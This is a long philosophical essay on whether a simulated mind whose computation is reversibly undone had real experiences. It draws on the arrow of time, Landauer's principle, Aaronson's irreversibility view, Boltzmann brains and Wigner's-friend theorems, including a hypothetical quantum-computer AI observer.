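Paul's vase illustrates that no backward run can take in new information from outside. The woman can't read a new letter during the backward run. The operator has to supply the old one again, unchanged, or the machine won't return to its starting state.

In practice, an operator would need to obtain Paul's last brain state before starting from it, most obviously by running the ten seconds forwards. Paul's sense of counting upwards might then belong entirely to that earlier run. The novel illustrates Corbin's answer but can't support it, because Egan decides what Paul feels. Fehlinger wondered whether such cases could be used as evidence that no Turing machine can be conscious. That would require showing that Corbin's answer is impossible as well as strange, and a functionalist could still avoid that conclusion by denying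 that the backward run carries out the right program.

Hal, the list member Corbin was replying to, doubted that the question was meaningful and suggested that they should "un-ask" it. His doubt has some basis, because whichever answer is right, the memory ends up blank and the woman never says anything that could count as evidence. Corbin's own premise also supports Hal's view, because if nobody can say which way time is going, it is hard to see what would make one run the backward one.

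### Undoing a computation is not reversing time

Corbin's premise may be true of the universe as a whole, but not of a machine in a room. During the backward run, the operator's watch goes from 3 to 6 and their tea cools. Anyone in the room can therefore tell that the woman's decision disappeared before her bad mood did.

News outlets including *Newsweek* and *Cosmopolitan* repeated a claim that physicists had reversed time on an IBM quantum computer. Aaronson pointed out in *Can we reverse time to before this hypefest started?* that anyone who simulates a reversible process can "reverse the direction of time" in this sense by running the simulation backward, while time in the laboratory goes on as before.

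A world in which time itself reversed would be very different. *The View from No-when* (Callender, 1998) begins with Philip K. Dick's novel *Counter-Clock World*, in which the direction of time flips in 1986 and entropy starts to fall. The inhabitants have evidently noticed the change, since they call the new period the "Hogarth Phase".

The physicist Ludwig Boltzmann thought that creatures in a reversed world would notice nothing unusual. He suggested that entropy might be falling in some regions of the universe, and that living things there would call the low-entropy direction the past. He compared this to how people call the direction of the earth's centre "down", though that direction differs from place to place. If memories reverse along with everything else, a reversed world may be our own world described in the opposite time order. In that case, it's easy to agree with Corbin that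 its people feel what we feel. But we can't infer from this what happens when an operator reverses one machine and not the rest of the world.

### Nerves that fire the wrong way

Tim Maudlin, who devised the Olympia machine, doesn't accept Corbin's answer even for a completely reversed person. In his essay "On the Passing of Time", he imagines a duplicate of you in which every physical process runs backwards. Signals in its neurons travel up the axon to the cell body and out along the dendrites, the reverse of their path in yours. Its retinas emit light instead of absorbing it, and the light happens to match the objects in front of it. Nobody has studied a living thing that works like this, so Maudlin thinks we have no reason to suppose the duplicate has any mental states.

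This is an argument from lack of evidence, and it doesn't show that the duplicate feels nothing. It also applies only partly to a computer. A Toffoli gate is its own inverse, so each gate performs the same operation in the backward run as in the forward run. But the simulated neurons behave strangely, because their impulses run from axon to dendrites.

The order of her thoughts is a bigger problem. Suppose the woman adds 3 and 5 in her head. The backward run begins with her belief that the answer is 8 and ends before she has thought of the question, so she doesn't reach the belief from anything. If reasoning means that one thought leads to another, she doesn't reason on the way back, even though her brain goes through every state it went through when she did. A steady toothache might survive reversal better, because one moment of it is much like the next. A backward run might therefore contain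 some sensations but no thinking.

A supporter of Corbin could object that "leads to" assumes a direction of time, which may not be a basic feature of the world. Maudlin thinks it is. Feser (2013), in *Maudlin on time and the fundamentality of physics*, quotes an interview in which Maudlin says that time passes from past to future by its own nature, and that the laws of physics restrict which later states can come from earlier ones. Healey (2008), in *The Metaphysics Within Physics*, a review of the book that contains the essay, says Maudlin takes laws and a directed time as given and uses these two things to explain everything else.

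The philosophers David Albert and Barry Loewer think time gets its direction from entropy. In their view, the basic laws treat both directions alike, and one end of time counts as the past because entropy was extremely low there. *Two Accounts of Laws and Time* contrasts Maudlin's approach with Albert's, and *The Arrow of Time*, an encyclopedia article, calls the two kinds of theory intrinsic and extrinsic.

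The choice matters for Maudlin's duplicate if its whole world is reversed with it. Farr points out in *Causation and Time Reversal* that a "backwards-in-time" world is ambiguous, because it may or may not swap causes with effects. If entropy decides which event is the cause, then in the reversed world the light still makes the duplicate see, and its neurons only appear to fire the wrong way because we have described the events in the wrong order. If time instead has its own direction, the neurons really do fire the wrong way.

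The choice matters much less for the woman. The low-entropy beginning of the universe came before both of her runs, so on either theory the operator's clock shows the order of cause and effect. On both theories, flipping her mood bit at clock 4 changes what happens at clocks 5 and 6, so both sides should agree that her conclusions come before her reasons on the way back. To defend Corbin's answer for an uncomputed mind, one would have to show that the mind has its own direction, which can be opposite to that of everything around it.

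### Whether a computer's memory must follow entropy

The physicist L. S. Schulman argued in 2005 that a computer cannot have its own direction in time. Maroney (2007), in *Does a Computer have an Arrow of Time?*, sets out Schulman's argument and replies to it. Schulman compared the parts of a computer with features of our sense of time, such as remembering the past but not the future, and judged them similar enough for one to stand in for the other. He reasoned that computers have to erase information, which by Landauer's principle gives off heat and raises entropy. He concluded that a computer can only work in the direction in which entropy increases, and that our own sense of time must point the same way. Stephen Hawking similarly argued that computer memories would work backwards if entropy were falling.

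Maroney agrees that computations can have a direction, and his example is the operation that resets a bit to 0.

| Operation | What it does | What a film of it shows when played backwards |
|---|---|---|
| NOT | 0→1, 1→0 | 0→1, 1→0 |
| Reset to zero | 0→0, 1→0 | 0→0 or 0→1 |

A NOT operation played backwards is still a NOT operation. A reset played backwards starts at 0 and may end at either 0 or 1. Maroney calls this indeterministic operation "unset from zero". A film of an ordinary computer, played backwards, therefore doesn't show a computer running a program.

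Reversible hardware makes the backward run deterministic, but that run still simulates a different operation from the forward one. Suppose the machine keeps a copy of the bit it wants to reset, and uses a gate that flips the bit if the copy is 1. Writing the copy first, the pair 1, 1 becomes 1, 0, and the pair 0, 0 stays the same, so the bit always ends at 0. On the way back, the same gate turns 1, 0 into 1, 1 and leaves 0, 0 unchanged. Considered without its copy, the bit goes from 0 to either 0 or 1. Maroney argues that the gate hasn't changed, but it now simulates an unset instead of a reset.

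When the simulated woman forgets where she put the teapot, the machine's history still contains the location. The backward run uses that history to restore the location to her memory, although she hasn't looked for the teapot and nobody has told her where it is. Human brains don't recover forgotten information from such a record. This is the best technical reason for thinking that the backward run doesn't simply repeat her experience, because in this respect it is a different computation.

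Maroney and Schulman disagree about whether the direction of a computation has to match the direction of entropy. A machine in our world could perform the inverse of each operation in a program, from last to first, with each reset replaced by an unset, which makes a random choice. A film of this machine played backwards would show entropy falling, each unset turned back into a reset, and the original program running in its proper order. If a world with falling entropy is possible, that program can run in it.

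| Case, on hardware that gives off heat | Order of the program's steps | Entropy |
|---|---|---|
| Forward run | First to last | Rises |
| Operator undoes the run | Last to first | Rises |
| Forward run, in a reversed world | Last to first | Falls |
| Undoing, in a reversed world | First to last | Falls |

The program's steps occur in the same order whether an operator undoes the computation or the world runs in reverse, but entropy changes differently in the two cases. Corbin treats them as one case.

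Maroney also found a hidden assumption in Schulman's use of Landauer's principle. Physicists derive the principle by assuming that the surroundings start in a thermal state that is statistically independent of the machine's state. In a world with falling entropy, that condition holds at the end of the process instead of the beginning, and the same derivation shows that resetting a random bit releases at most kT ln 2 of heat, instead of at least that much. Schulman's premise is only true in a world where entropy rises, so it can't show what computers would do in a world where entropy falls.

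Hawking also argued that a computer that remembers something is correlated with its surroundings, and that if the universe had to end in a low-entropy state, such correlations would have to disappear over time. Maroney replies that Hawking confuses two kinds of correlation. Entropy rises when particles become correlated in ways that nobody can use, whereas a memory is useful only because somebody can read it, and making one needn't increase entropy. Maroney imagines a nearly reversible computer that survives the midpoint of a universe with low entropy at both ends. It would have to change its power source, but he sees nothing that would stop it from learning new things for a long time after entropy had begun to fall.

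This reply shows what physics allows, but not that creatures with memories would be likely to arise where entropy falls. Maroney says that our sense of time might still have to follow entropy for some other reason, and suggests looking at biochemistry, where complex structures survive only because energy keeps flowing through them. If our sense of time comes from biochemistry in this way, it can't come from information processing, and at least one aspect of conscious experience doesn't depend on the states of a computer alone. If it comes from information processing, it is independent of entropy.

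Neither possibility helps Corbin much. If the woman's sense of time comes from biochemistry, she lacks it on both runs, because chips have no biochemistry. If it comes from the operations her program performs, it may differ on the backward run, which performs different operations.

### Where the sense of time's direction comes from

*Do Brains Have an Arrow of Time?* (2014) argues for the biochemical explanation. Chemical processes in the brain depend on spontaneous increases in entropy, such as the diffusion of molecules when memories form, so mental processes can run in only one direction. In *The Second Law of Thermodynamics and the Psychological Arrow of Time* (2019), Hemmo and Shenker think it is too early to say. The brain is an open system, so some of its processes may lower its entropy as it becomes more complex, and nobody knows which processes give us our sense of time.

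Hemmo and Shenker also reject the more common view that this sense comes from the low entropy of the early universe. The total entropy of the universe can rise while it falls in some places, so we can't infer from the general trend what is happening in the relevant part of a brain. Defenders reply that in a typical universe with a low-entropy beginning, most parts follow the trend. Hemmo and Shenker answer that we judge what is typical from the part of the universe we observe, so we can't then use it to explain what we observe. In *Disentangling Boltzmann Brains, the Time-Asymmetry of Memory, and the Second Law*, Wolpert, Rovelli and Scharnhorst (2025) similarly warn that arguments about the second law, the low-entropy past and the reliability of our evidence often rely on one another and can easily become circular.

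Boltzmann's comparison with "down" has a gap too. We feel which way is down because organs in the inner ear respond to gravity, but nobody has found an organ that responds to entropy.

Hemmo and Shenker propose that the sense of time's direction comes from some physical asymmetry, which needn't involve entropy, in the same parts of the brain that produce the experience. They even suggest that we project this direction onto the world, so that entropy counts as increasing towards the future only because of how our brains work. In the ideal case, someone who examined a brain at a single instant could tell which direction in time was the person's past.

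This gives Corbin the kind of internal direction he needs. The woman's three bits are 1, 1, 0 at clock 4, as they were at clock 2. Judging by the bits, both times she has read the news and become upset but hasn't yet thought of tea. She would then feel that she was moving from the letter towards the tea, even while the operator watched her go the other way. Paul, in the novel, could count upwards for the same reason.

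But besides the three bits, the machine needs a part that controls whether it adds to her memory or clears it, and at clock 4 that part is in a different state in the two runs. Similarly, a brain and its reversed duplicate may have all their particles in the same places, but the particles are moving in opposite directions. If her sense of time depends on what her brain is about to do as well as on what it contains, an examiner who looked at the whole machine would find a difference between the two runs. Hemmo and Shenker also insist that the asymmetry belong to something that has experiences. A pendulum clock distinguishes before from after without feeling anything, and they say the same is true of a physical Turing machine.

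The remaining answer, that she has a reversed experience, is most plausible on ordinary hardware. Today's chips give off heat whether they run a reversible program forward or backward, so entropy rises by the operator's clock both times. If her sense of time came from the physical processes in the chips, she would live through the hour from the tea to the letter. *[LINK] Could a Quantum Computer Have Subjective Experience?*, a forum post about Aaronson's talk, asks what the "untorture" of a simulated person would feel like. On this view, the experience would run from the end of the torture back to before it started, but the victim would never feel the pain easing, because at each moment all memory of the worse pain would already be gone.

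She could never tell anyone about it either. To report that time had seemed to run backwards, she would have to remember one moment of the backward run at the next. That run removes her memories of the hour and brings back things she had forgotten, but it never forms a memory of the backward run. The operator could add a bit that recorded what happened on the way back and let her read it. But she would then form new memories, and the machine would not return to its starting state unless the operator undid those too.

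## Whether an experience happened if every trace of it is undone

Suppose the simulated woman was upset while her program ran forwards. The operator has since undone that hour of the simulation, so she has no memory of it and nothing inside the machine shows that she ever read a letter. Does that mean she was never upset?

A perfectly undone process leaves no evidence that anybody had an experience. But that doesn't mean nobody had one, unless an experience must leave a lasting trace in order to have happened.

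In the three-bit example, the woman's memory held 1, 1, 1 at clock 3 and 0, 0, 0 at clock 6. Returning the bits to 0 didn't change the fact that they had been 1. Likewise, if her feelings depended only on what her simulated brain was doing at the time, undoing the hour didn't change whether she had them. Someone who thinks it did has to say that experience also depends on what happens to its traces afterwards, or on what could happen to them.

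### Burning the records

During his 2014 talk, Aaronson discussed with audience members whether destroying all records of an atrocity like the Holocaust, everywhere in the physical world, would cause it "never to have happened". Many in the audience were surprised that he was willing to accept that it would.

He explained that he meant something far more extreme than destroying records in the usual sense. If someone burned the books, destroyed the museums' collections and silenced the witnesses, the crime would still have left traces in the exact arrangement of the air and soil, and in light travelling away from the earth. To remove those traces too, someone would have to reverse every physical event in the region of the earth, so that the dead came back to life and everybody returned to the state they were in before the atrocity began. He said that we have no experience of anything like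 this outside certain quantum interference experiments.

Reversing even one hour on Earth would be extraordinarily hard. Light that left Earth an hour ago is already more than a billion kilometres away, and sending it back would have required mirrors in place before it went past.

Aaronson also imagines a supernova that destroys the earth and leaves only debris and light. By the time our radio signals reach any aliens, they are too faint to detect, so nobody will ever find out that humans existed. He says that our joys and sufferings were still real because "the universe knows", in the sense that photons carry traces of them through space.

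| What happens | What still carries a trace |
|---|---|
| You forget a bad dream | Your brain and its surroundings |
| A government burns its files and kills the witnesses | Air, soil and departing light |
| A supernova destroys the earth | Debris and departing light |
| An operator reloads a saved state on an ordinary computer | The machine's waste heat |
| An operator uncomputes an hour on ideal hardware | Nothing in the machine, but the operator remembers running it |
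| A particle's two paths recombine, after a simulation ran and was reversed on one of them | Nothing that shows which path the particle took |

### When the suffering would not be real

Aaronson says his view would lead you to say that suffering wasn't real in one situation, where there is no evidence of it and the laws of physics rule out any. His example is a double-slit experiment, in which a particle can reach a screen through either of two slits and the two paths interfere. In his example, the suffering occurs on only one path, which then recombines with the other. If anything had recorded the suffering, it would also have recorded which path the particle took, and the interference would have disappeared.

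He says that nothing we know should make us call this case suffering at all, as opposed to a "quantum-computational simulation of suffering". This is different from saying that somebody suffered but we may ignore it because we will never have evidence. If there was suffering after all, he adds, we could make it up to the victims by simulating them again, resurrected and full of joy, in both slits. That would help only if his view were wrong, since otherwise the joy would be no more real than the suffering.

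Resuna, the commenter who had asked about running the same mind N times, thought it "cowardly" to argue that terror and torture are real only if there is evidence of them. Aaronson replied that this might be a misunderstanding of his view, and answered with the supernova example. That answers the simplest version of the charge, since he doesn't require anyone to have the evidence or even to be able to get it. But on his view the reality of suffering still depends on traces, and a photon in empty space seems no more relevant to whether somebody was in pain than a file in an archive.

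His condition about evidence also covers fewer cases than it seems to. When the operator uncomputes the woman's hour, the machine definitely runs; it isn't in a superposition of running and not running. The operator can record in a logbook that it ran without preventing the memory from returning to its starting state. In a thought experiment by the physicist David Deutsch, a similar message survives the reversal of an observer. An operator who knows the program, the starting state and the letter can also work out afterwards every step her simulated brain went through. So there is excellent evidence of what the machine did, and no law of physics forbids that evidence. Aaronson would still say the woman had no experience, but his reason would have to be that the run was reversible, not that evidence of it couldn't exist.

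### A thousand boxes

Davenport and Olum (2010), in *Are there Boltzmann brains in the vacuum?*, describe a case in which it would matter to you whether an undone simulation counts as having had an experience. They consider Boltzmann brains that might briefly arise in completely empty space. Such a brain can't send out any lasting signal, because the state of the space as a whole never changes. They compare the brain to a reversible computer that performs a computation and then undoes it.

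One thought experiment puts a computer in one path of a double-slit experiment. An electron that takes the upper path starts a long reversible computation. When the computer has finished, it runs backwards to its starting state and sends the electron on exactly as it arrived. An electron that takes the lower path is only delayed, so that both journeys to the screen take the same time. If an interference pattern builds up over many electrons, the computation left no trace.

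You could say that the computer performed the computation, that it didn't, or that it did with 50 per cent probability. Davenport and Olum say that asking which is right would normally be meaningless, like asking which path the electron took. But suppose that the computation simulates a human brain, and that there are 1,000 of these boxes and 10 ordinary computers that also simulate human thought. Tonight, while you are asleep, somebody copies the state of your brain into all 1,010 machines and destroys your body. When you wake up, how likely is it that you are in one of the boxes?

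| Which boxed simulations count | Boxed against ordinary | Chance that you are in a box |
|---|---|---|
| All of them | 1,000 to 10 | 99% |
| Half, because each ran with 50 per cent probability | 500 to 10 | 98% |
| None | 0 to 10 | 0% |

Suppose also that the boxed simulations will have toothache while they run and the ordinary ones won't. You should then dread the morning only if the boxes count. Asking the simulations afterwards couldn't settle whether they do, because only the ten ordinary ones would be able to answer, and both sides expect all ten to report a painless morning.

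In Davenport and Olum's next version of the experiment, some of the computers stop just before they would start to run backwards, and the experimenters open those boxes, so that traces escape. One might count these simulations but not the ones that the computers reverse. On that count, if the experimenters plan to open 200 boxes and expect to find a finished simulation in half of them, the odds that you are in a box are 100 to 10, or about 91 per cent. If they change their minds at the last moment and leave every box shut, the chance is zero, even though you may already have spent the morning wondering which machine you were in.

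Davenport and Olum find this hard to accept, because it means that whether a thought is real depends on what happens after somebody has it. The same difficulty arises in empty space, where a measuring device might detect a fluctuating brain and so make its existence permanent after the brain has already had many thoughts.

They suggest that this may be no worse than accepting, as physicists already do, that only a later measurement can establish the reality of an electron's spin pointing in a particular direction. The comparison is reasonable for the boxes, where the electron is in a superposition of starting the simulation and not starting it. It helps much less with the uncomputed woman, because her program definitely ran.

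The case for leaving out the fluctuating brains is that they can't affect anything. They could never pass the Turing test, because nobody could talk to them, and Davenport and Olum quote William James's principle that "a difference that makes no difference is no difference". But a person in a perfectly sealed box couldn't affect anything outside it either, and if somebody sealed us in one without our knowledge, it would be very strange to say that we no longer counted as observers. Descartes's "I think, therefore I am" raises another objection, because anyone who excludes a brain that is thinking this very thought has to say that the brain is wrong.

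Davenport and Olum conclude that neither including nor excluding these brains is completely satisfactory, and leave the question open. Their box example can't show that an undone simulation has experience, because you have to decide whether it does before you can work out the odds. But it is hard to call the question meaningless if you expect to wake up as one of the machines.

### Who had the experience

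*The extended Wigner's friend, many- and single-worlds and reasoning from observation* (Steane, 2026) is mainly about thought experiments in which one observer reverses another. Steane asks who would have had the experience that was undone. He proposes that physicists use the word "observation" only for outcomes that can't later be completely erased. He thinks practically all human experience so far meets this condition, and he doubts anyone could isolate a person well enough to reverse them.

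Suppose a process produced a conscious experience and somebody then reversed the process. Steane points out that this may have happened to each of us many times, with no influence on who we are now. It is therefore debatable whether you could point at somebody's body and correctly say that this person had the experience. He concludes that his account of quantum theory doesn't have to include a position on how consciousness relates to reversibility. He adds that trying to manipulate a conscious being to erase its experience would raise serious ethical problems.

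Steane's question is about the person who is there at the end. Nothing in the memory or character of the woman at clock 6 shows that she was upset, but the woman at clock 2 could still have been upset. When someone dies in pain, nobody is left afterwards whose pain it was, and we don't conclude that there was no pain. So the difficulty of finding someone afterwards whose experience it was is a poor reason to doubt that the experience happened, though it may affect what the woman at clock 6 has to complain about.

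In *On the significance of Wigner's Friend in contexts beyond quantum foundations*, Jones and Müller (2024) describe a similar case that doesn't need quantum theory. A machine makes two identical copies of a woman called Freya. One wakes up in a blue room and the other in a green room, and each notices the colour. After both go back to sleep, the experimenters erase their memories of the rooms and merge them into one Freya, who then wakes up. The question is whether she was in the green room.

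Forgetting something doesn't normally turn a person into someone else, and Freya is physically and psychologically continuous with both copies. Jones and Müller conclude that "I was in the green room" is ambiguous until somebody specifies what makes a person the same person over time. The ambiguity is in the word "I". They describe the case with two variables, one for what each copy observes, so they assume that one copy saw blue and the other saw green. We can therefore be unsure who had an experience without being unsure whether it happened.

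The case can't show that the copies had experiences, because it assumes that they were observers. In his talk slides, *Algorithmic idealism*, Müller says that his arguments about such private observations apply only to "speakable" ones, not to the felt quality of experience or the hard problem of consciousness.

Merging Freya's copies also differs from undoing what happened to them. A merge turns two different states into one, so it loses information, as an AND gate does. To undo the experiment without erasing anything, the operator would run each copy backwards to the moment of duplication, when the two were identical, and then reverse the duplication. Engineers could carry out Jones and Müller's version with simulated people on an ordinary computer, and its traces would remain in the air the computer had warmed.

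### The operation nobody remembers

Before some unpleasant medical procedures, doctors give patients midazolam, a sedative that also prevents them from forming memories. A patient may groan and pull away, yet remember nothing an hour later. Unless the drug also dulled the pain, most people would say the procedure hurt. So an experience doesn't have to leave a memory in the person who had it.

This example, the most familiar one of an experience that seems to leave nothing behind, leaves many traces. The patient's body warmed the air in the room, a monitor recorded her pulse, and the nurse heard her groans. Someone who believes that experience requires irreversible records can therefore agree that the patient was in pain.

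Suppose the traces disappear one at a time. The nurse forgets, the recording gets wiped and the bruise heals. Each loss makes the pain harder to discover, but none seems to make it less real. This suggests, but doesn't prove, that losing the last trace wouldn't make it less real either.

A defender of irreversible records has a good answer to this. Forgetting and wiping never remove the last trace, because they only move information into the surroundings, where it is harder to find. Extending the series therefore leads to cases like the supernova, never to an uncomputed hour. So amnesia doesn't refute the view, although it is still unclear what the escaping traces contributed to the pain.

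### Whether later events can settle earlier ones

People who reject the claim that undoing removes an experience usually argue that facts about the past don't depend on later records. If the woman was upset at clock 2, it will always be true that she was upset then, whatever the operator does afterwards.

Some facts about an event depend on what comes later. A remark becomes someone's last words, for example, only if they say nothing more. In Steane's example from physics, the exact location of a black hole's horizon depends on what happens to the black hole into the infinite future, and nobody considers this a flaw in general relativity. He uses this to defend the idea that an outcome counts as having happened if no later observation will ever conflict with it. This is a sensible way to decide when physicists may treat a measurement as finished. But pain seems different, because you can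 know that your tooth hurts now without knowing what will happen next year.

In Schrödinger's thought experiment, a quantum event may or may not release a poison that kills a cat in a sealed box. Aaronson argues that the experiment involves no cruelty. Anyone able to prove that the cat was in a superposition of alive and dead would also have enough control to turn the dead state back into the living one, and then it is unclear in what sense the cat was ever dead. This is plausible for death, because part of what we mean by death is that it is permanent. Permanence isn't part of what we mean by pain, so even if reviving the cat showed that it never really died, it wouldn't show that the poison caused no pain.

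Anyone who thinks that undoing an hour removes a real experience must therefore accept that a tortured woman never suffered if the operator later undoes the torture. If a power cut instead stops the backward run halfway and leaves a permanent trace, they must accept that she did suffer. During the torture, neither she nor the torturer could know which was true.

Aaronson's strict reading avoids this, because on that reading a mind that anybody could undo had no experience to remove. But it doesn't fit easily with his answer about the atrocity. The victims of the Holocaust were as conscious as we are. If somebody could run the earth's history backwards, the strict reading would imply that the victims had felt nothing even at the time, which is not credible. So either nobody can make a human atrocity "never to have happened", or the possibility of doing so refutes the view, as Aaronson conceded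 about mirrors around the earth.

A more radical view is that the past consists entirely of its traces, so anything without a remaining trace didn't happen. This would apply to everything, not just experience, so an unrecorded coin toss that was perfectly reversed would never have happened, and neither would the steps of an uncomputed calculation. Even this view wouldn't rule out the woman's hour unless the operator and the logbook were reversed too, because the logbook records that the program ran.

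## Reversing an observer in quantum experiments

An operator who undoes a simulation can keep a record that it ran. Could the simulated person also leave a record, and would it be evidence that she had experienced something? Physicists came to these questions through Wigner's friend, a thought experiment that Eugene Wigner published in 1961. The friend looks at a quantum object in a sealed laboratory, while Wigner stands outside and treats the laboratory, including the friend, as one isolated quantum system.

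Suppose the object is a quantum bit in an equal superposition of 0 and 1. The friend expects to see one value or the other, but Wigner's equations give him

(|0, friend saw 0⟩ + |1, friend saw 1⟩)/√2,

and this superposition lasts until he opens the door and asks her. Wigner thought this absurd, in a passage that Wiseman, Cavalcanti and Rieffel (2022), in *A “thoughtful” Local Friendliness no-go theorem*, quote at length. It implied that the friend had been in "suspended animation" until she answered, and to deny that a friend has impressions like one's own seemed to him close to solipsism. He concluded that the ordinary quantum equations must fail for conscious beings.

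If the equations hold for Wigner's friend, her evolution has an inverse, and someone with enough control over the laboratory could return her to the state she was in before she looked. Nobody does this in Wigner's own story.

### Deutsch's reversible observer

In *Quantum theory as a universal physical theory*, Deutsch (1985) proposed using such a reversal to test whether observation collapses a quantum state, leaving one alternative and destroying the rest. *A Consistent Approach to Modeling Quantum Observers* (Ring, 2025) describes the procedure. The experimenters prepare a particle whose spin points along the x-axis, which is an equal superposition of up and down along the z-axis. The particle passes through a magnet that separates up from down, then past the observer's sense organ, and ends in a storage ring. The observer writes down that she has seen a result, but not which one. The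 experimenters then undo her observation and measure the spin along the x-axis.

In the table, 0 means up and 1 means down. Each row gives the spin, the observer's memory and the note in each half of the superposition.

| Step | One half | Other half |
|---|---|---|
| Prepare the particle | 0, blank, no note | 1, blank, no note |
| Observe | 0, "saw 0", no note | 1, "saw 1", no note |
| Write the note | 0, "saw 0", note | 1, "saw 1", note |
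| Undo the observation | 0, blank, note | 1, blank, note |

In the last row the two halves differ only in the spin, as they did at the start, so the original superposition is intact. The final measurement therefore always gives the direction in which the experimenters prepared the spin. If looking had collapsed the state, only one of the halves would have remained, and the final measurement would give the prepared direction 50% of the time. The chance of getting that direction ten times in a row would then be about 1 in 1,000.

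The test works only because the note leaves out the result. If the observer had written "saw 0" or "saw 1", the note would still differ between the two halves after the reversal, and the interference would be lost. The same thing happened in the four-bit example when the machine kept a copy of its answer.

### What the note is evidence of

Andrew M, a contributor to The Philosophy Forum, quotes Deutsch as saying that a record that the observer knew the spin remains after the reversal. Andrew M thinks this record demonstrates to both her and Wigner that she made a definite measurement. Ring calls the record "somewhat of a red herring" because it is ideally always there, the experimenters could erase it along with everything else, and the test for collapse works without it.

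Ring is right about the test for collapse. Whether the note is evidence of anything else depends on how the machine writes it. If a gate writes the note in every run, the note would be there even if the observer had never looked, so it isn't evidence that she did. If the gate writes the note only when her memory isn't blank, the note is good evidence that her memory once held a result, although it no longer does.

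Even then, the note isn't evidence that there was only one result. Quantum operations act separately on each half of the superposition, and in each half the observer has a single value in memory and writes the same note. On the Everett, or many-worlds, interpretation, every outcome occurs in its own branch, so two versions of her wrote it. Someone who thinks only one outcome occurred expects the same note.

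The note by itself also doesn't show that she experienced anything, since a circuit with a handful of quantum bits could produce it. If it came instead from a detailed emulation of a person who had looked, thought about it and decided to write, it would be as much evidence of experience as any other emulation's claim to be conscious. The reversal doesn't make that evidence stronger or weaker. Under the condition for consciousness that Aaronson explored, the observer would have no experience at any point, because somebody could reverse her. She wouldn't meet the condition even if the note were carved in stone, since the note is the same in both halves of the superposition and so doesn't amplify the microscopic event she saw.

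An undone observation can leave behind much more than a note. *Universal Quantum Computation in a Wigner's Friend Framework* (Cladera-Rosselló, Horvat and colleagues, 2026) describes a friend who can only read simple instructions and carry them out on a register of bits. Wigner sends her a superposition of two instructions, such as "do nothing" and "flip the first bit". She reads the message and obeys it, and Wigner resets everything in the laboratory, including her memory, except the register. He rotates the message by some angle, sends it back, and repeats the cycle. The register ends up rotated by that angle, which neither instruction could have done alone. By repeating this whole procedure, Wigner can carry out any quantum computation on the register, although the friend remembers none of it.

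The protocol fails if information about what the friend did leaks out. The experimenters tested a very small version in which a single photon represented every component, with its path standing for the friend's memory. The photon's final states matched the intended ones with an average fidelity of 98.85 per cent. The register's final state depends on what the friend does in both halves of the superposition. This dependence is a reason to think that both readings physically took place, but it doesn't show that anybody experienced them.

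### Whether an undone observation had a result

In 2020, Kok-Wei Bong and colleagues turned Wigner's puzzle into a theorem about measurable quantities, the Local Friendliness theorem. In its simplest version, Charlie, the friend, works in a sealed laboratory that belongs to Alice, and Bob is far away. Charlie and Bob each receive one of two entangled quantum bits, whose measurement results are linked in ways that their separate states can't account for. Charlie measures his bit and gets a result c, either +1 or −1.

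Alice then picks one of two settings at random. With setting 1 she opens the laboratory, asks Charlie what he saw, and takes his answer as her result. With setting 2 she undoes Charlie's observation and measures his bit herself in a different way. Bob also picks one of two ways to measure his bit.

Laux and Cavalcanti (2026), in *Extended Wigner's Friend Scenarios with Agent-like Observers on Quantum Computers*, state the theorem with two assumptions:

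- **Absoluteness of Observed Events.** Whatever an observer sees is a single fact, and not a fact only relative to that observer or to one branch of the world.
- **Local Agency.** A freely made choice is correlated only with relevant events in its future light cone, the region that a light signal sent at the moment of choice could reach.

Let A₁ and A₂ be Alice's results with her two settings, and B₁ and B₂ Bob's, each +1 or −1. Angle brackets stand for the average of a product over many runs. The two assumptions imply that

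S = −⟨A₁B₁⟩ + ⟨A₁B₂⟩ − ⟨A₂B₁⟩ − ⟨A₂B₂⟩ − 2 ≤ 0.

One can prove this using only the runs in which Alice undoes Charlie's observation. If observed events are absolute, Charlie had a result c in those runs too. Local Agency implies that c is related to Bob's results in the same way whatever Alice chooses, so c can replace A₁ in the formula. Alice's own measurement gives a result a, and Bob's gives a result b.

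The relevant terms add up to −b(c + a) when Bob picks his first measurement and b(c − a) when he picks his second. These sums are at most |c + a| and |c − a|, respectively. Since a and c are each +1 or −1, one of these limits is always 2 and the other 0. Bob's choice doesn't affect how often a and c agree, so the averages can't add up to more than 2, and S can't exceed 0.

Quantum theory predicts that with suitable measurements each of the four averages contributes about 0.707, which makes S about 0.828. If an experiment with a real observer gave that value, at least one of the assumptions would be false.

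Bell's theorem, an older result of the same kind, requires a further assumption, such as that measurements have predetermined results. The proof above requires only that Charlie's result was a fact in the runs where Alice undid it. This is a quantum version of the claim that if the simulated woman was upset, it will always be true that she was. Anyone who still accepts Local Agency after such an experiment can't say that Charlie saw one definite value and that the reversal merely destroyed the evidence.

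The theorem doesn't undermine the claim about the woman. Her letter has the same contents throughout and her program isn't in a superposition, so no inequality limits claims about her hour. In *What is it like to be unitarily reversed?*, Evans draws a similar contrast with classical physics, where a sealed system with a bounded range of states eventually returns almost exactly to its starting state. No record remains of what happened in between, but we still consider those events real.

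In Charlie's case too, the theorem casts doubt on whether there was a single absolute result, but not on whether he saw something. In the many-worlds interpretation, for instance, he saw both values, one in each branch.

### A friend on a quantum computer

Bong and colleagues also ran an experiment that violated inequalities of this kind, but their friends were photon paths, which few people would call observers. A human friend would be more convincing, but nobody could plausibly reverse one. Wiseman and colleagues therefore proposed a friend called QUALL-E, a human-level AI running on a quantum computer. Their version of the theorem, published in final form in 2023, has four metaphysical assumptions and two technological ones.

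| Assumption | Content |
|---|---|
| Local Agency | A free choice is correlated only with relevant events in its future light cone |
| Physical Supervenience | Any thought depends on a physical process in a bounded region of space and time |
| Ego Absolutism | My communicable thoughts are absolutely real, and not just real relative to someone or something |
| Friendliness | Anyone who proves at least my equal in open-ended conversation has thoughts, and those they communicate are as real as mine |
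| Human-Level Artificial Intelligence | Engineers can build an AI with human-level ability |
| Universal Quantum Computing | Engineers can build a quantum computer large and fast enough to run it |

The four metaphysical assumptions imply the same inequality for QUALL-E. If the two technological assumptions are also true, experimenters could violate it. At least one of the six must therefore be false. Wiseman and colleagues chose them so that each of six approaches to quantum theory denies one. Physicists who say that quantum theory needs no interpretation deny none of them, so the theorem rules out their position.

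If experience requires irreversibility, then Friendliness is false, at least on Aaronson's strict reading of the requirement, under which a mind that anyone could reverse has no experience. QUALL-E might talk as well as a human and still experience nothing, even in the runs where Alice asks what it saw without reversing it.

The looser reading, on which only a reversal that actually happens rules out experience, conflicts with Local Agency instead. On that reading, QUALL-E had an experience if Alice later chose to ask about it, but not if she chose to reverse QUALL-E. Her choice would be correlated with something that had already happened.

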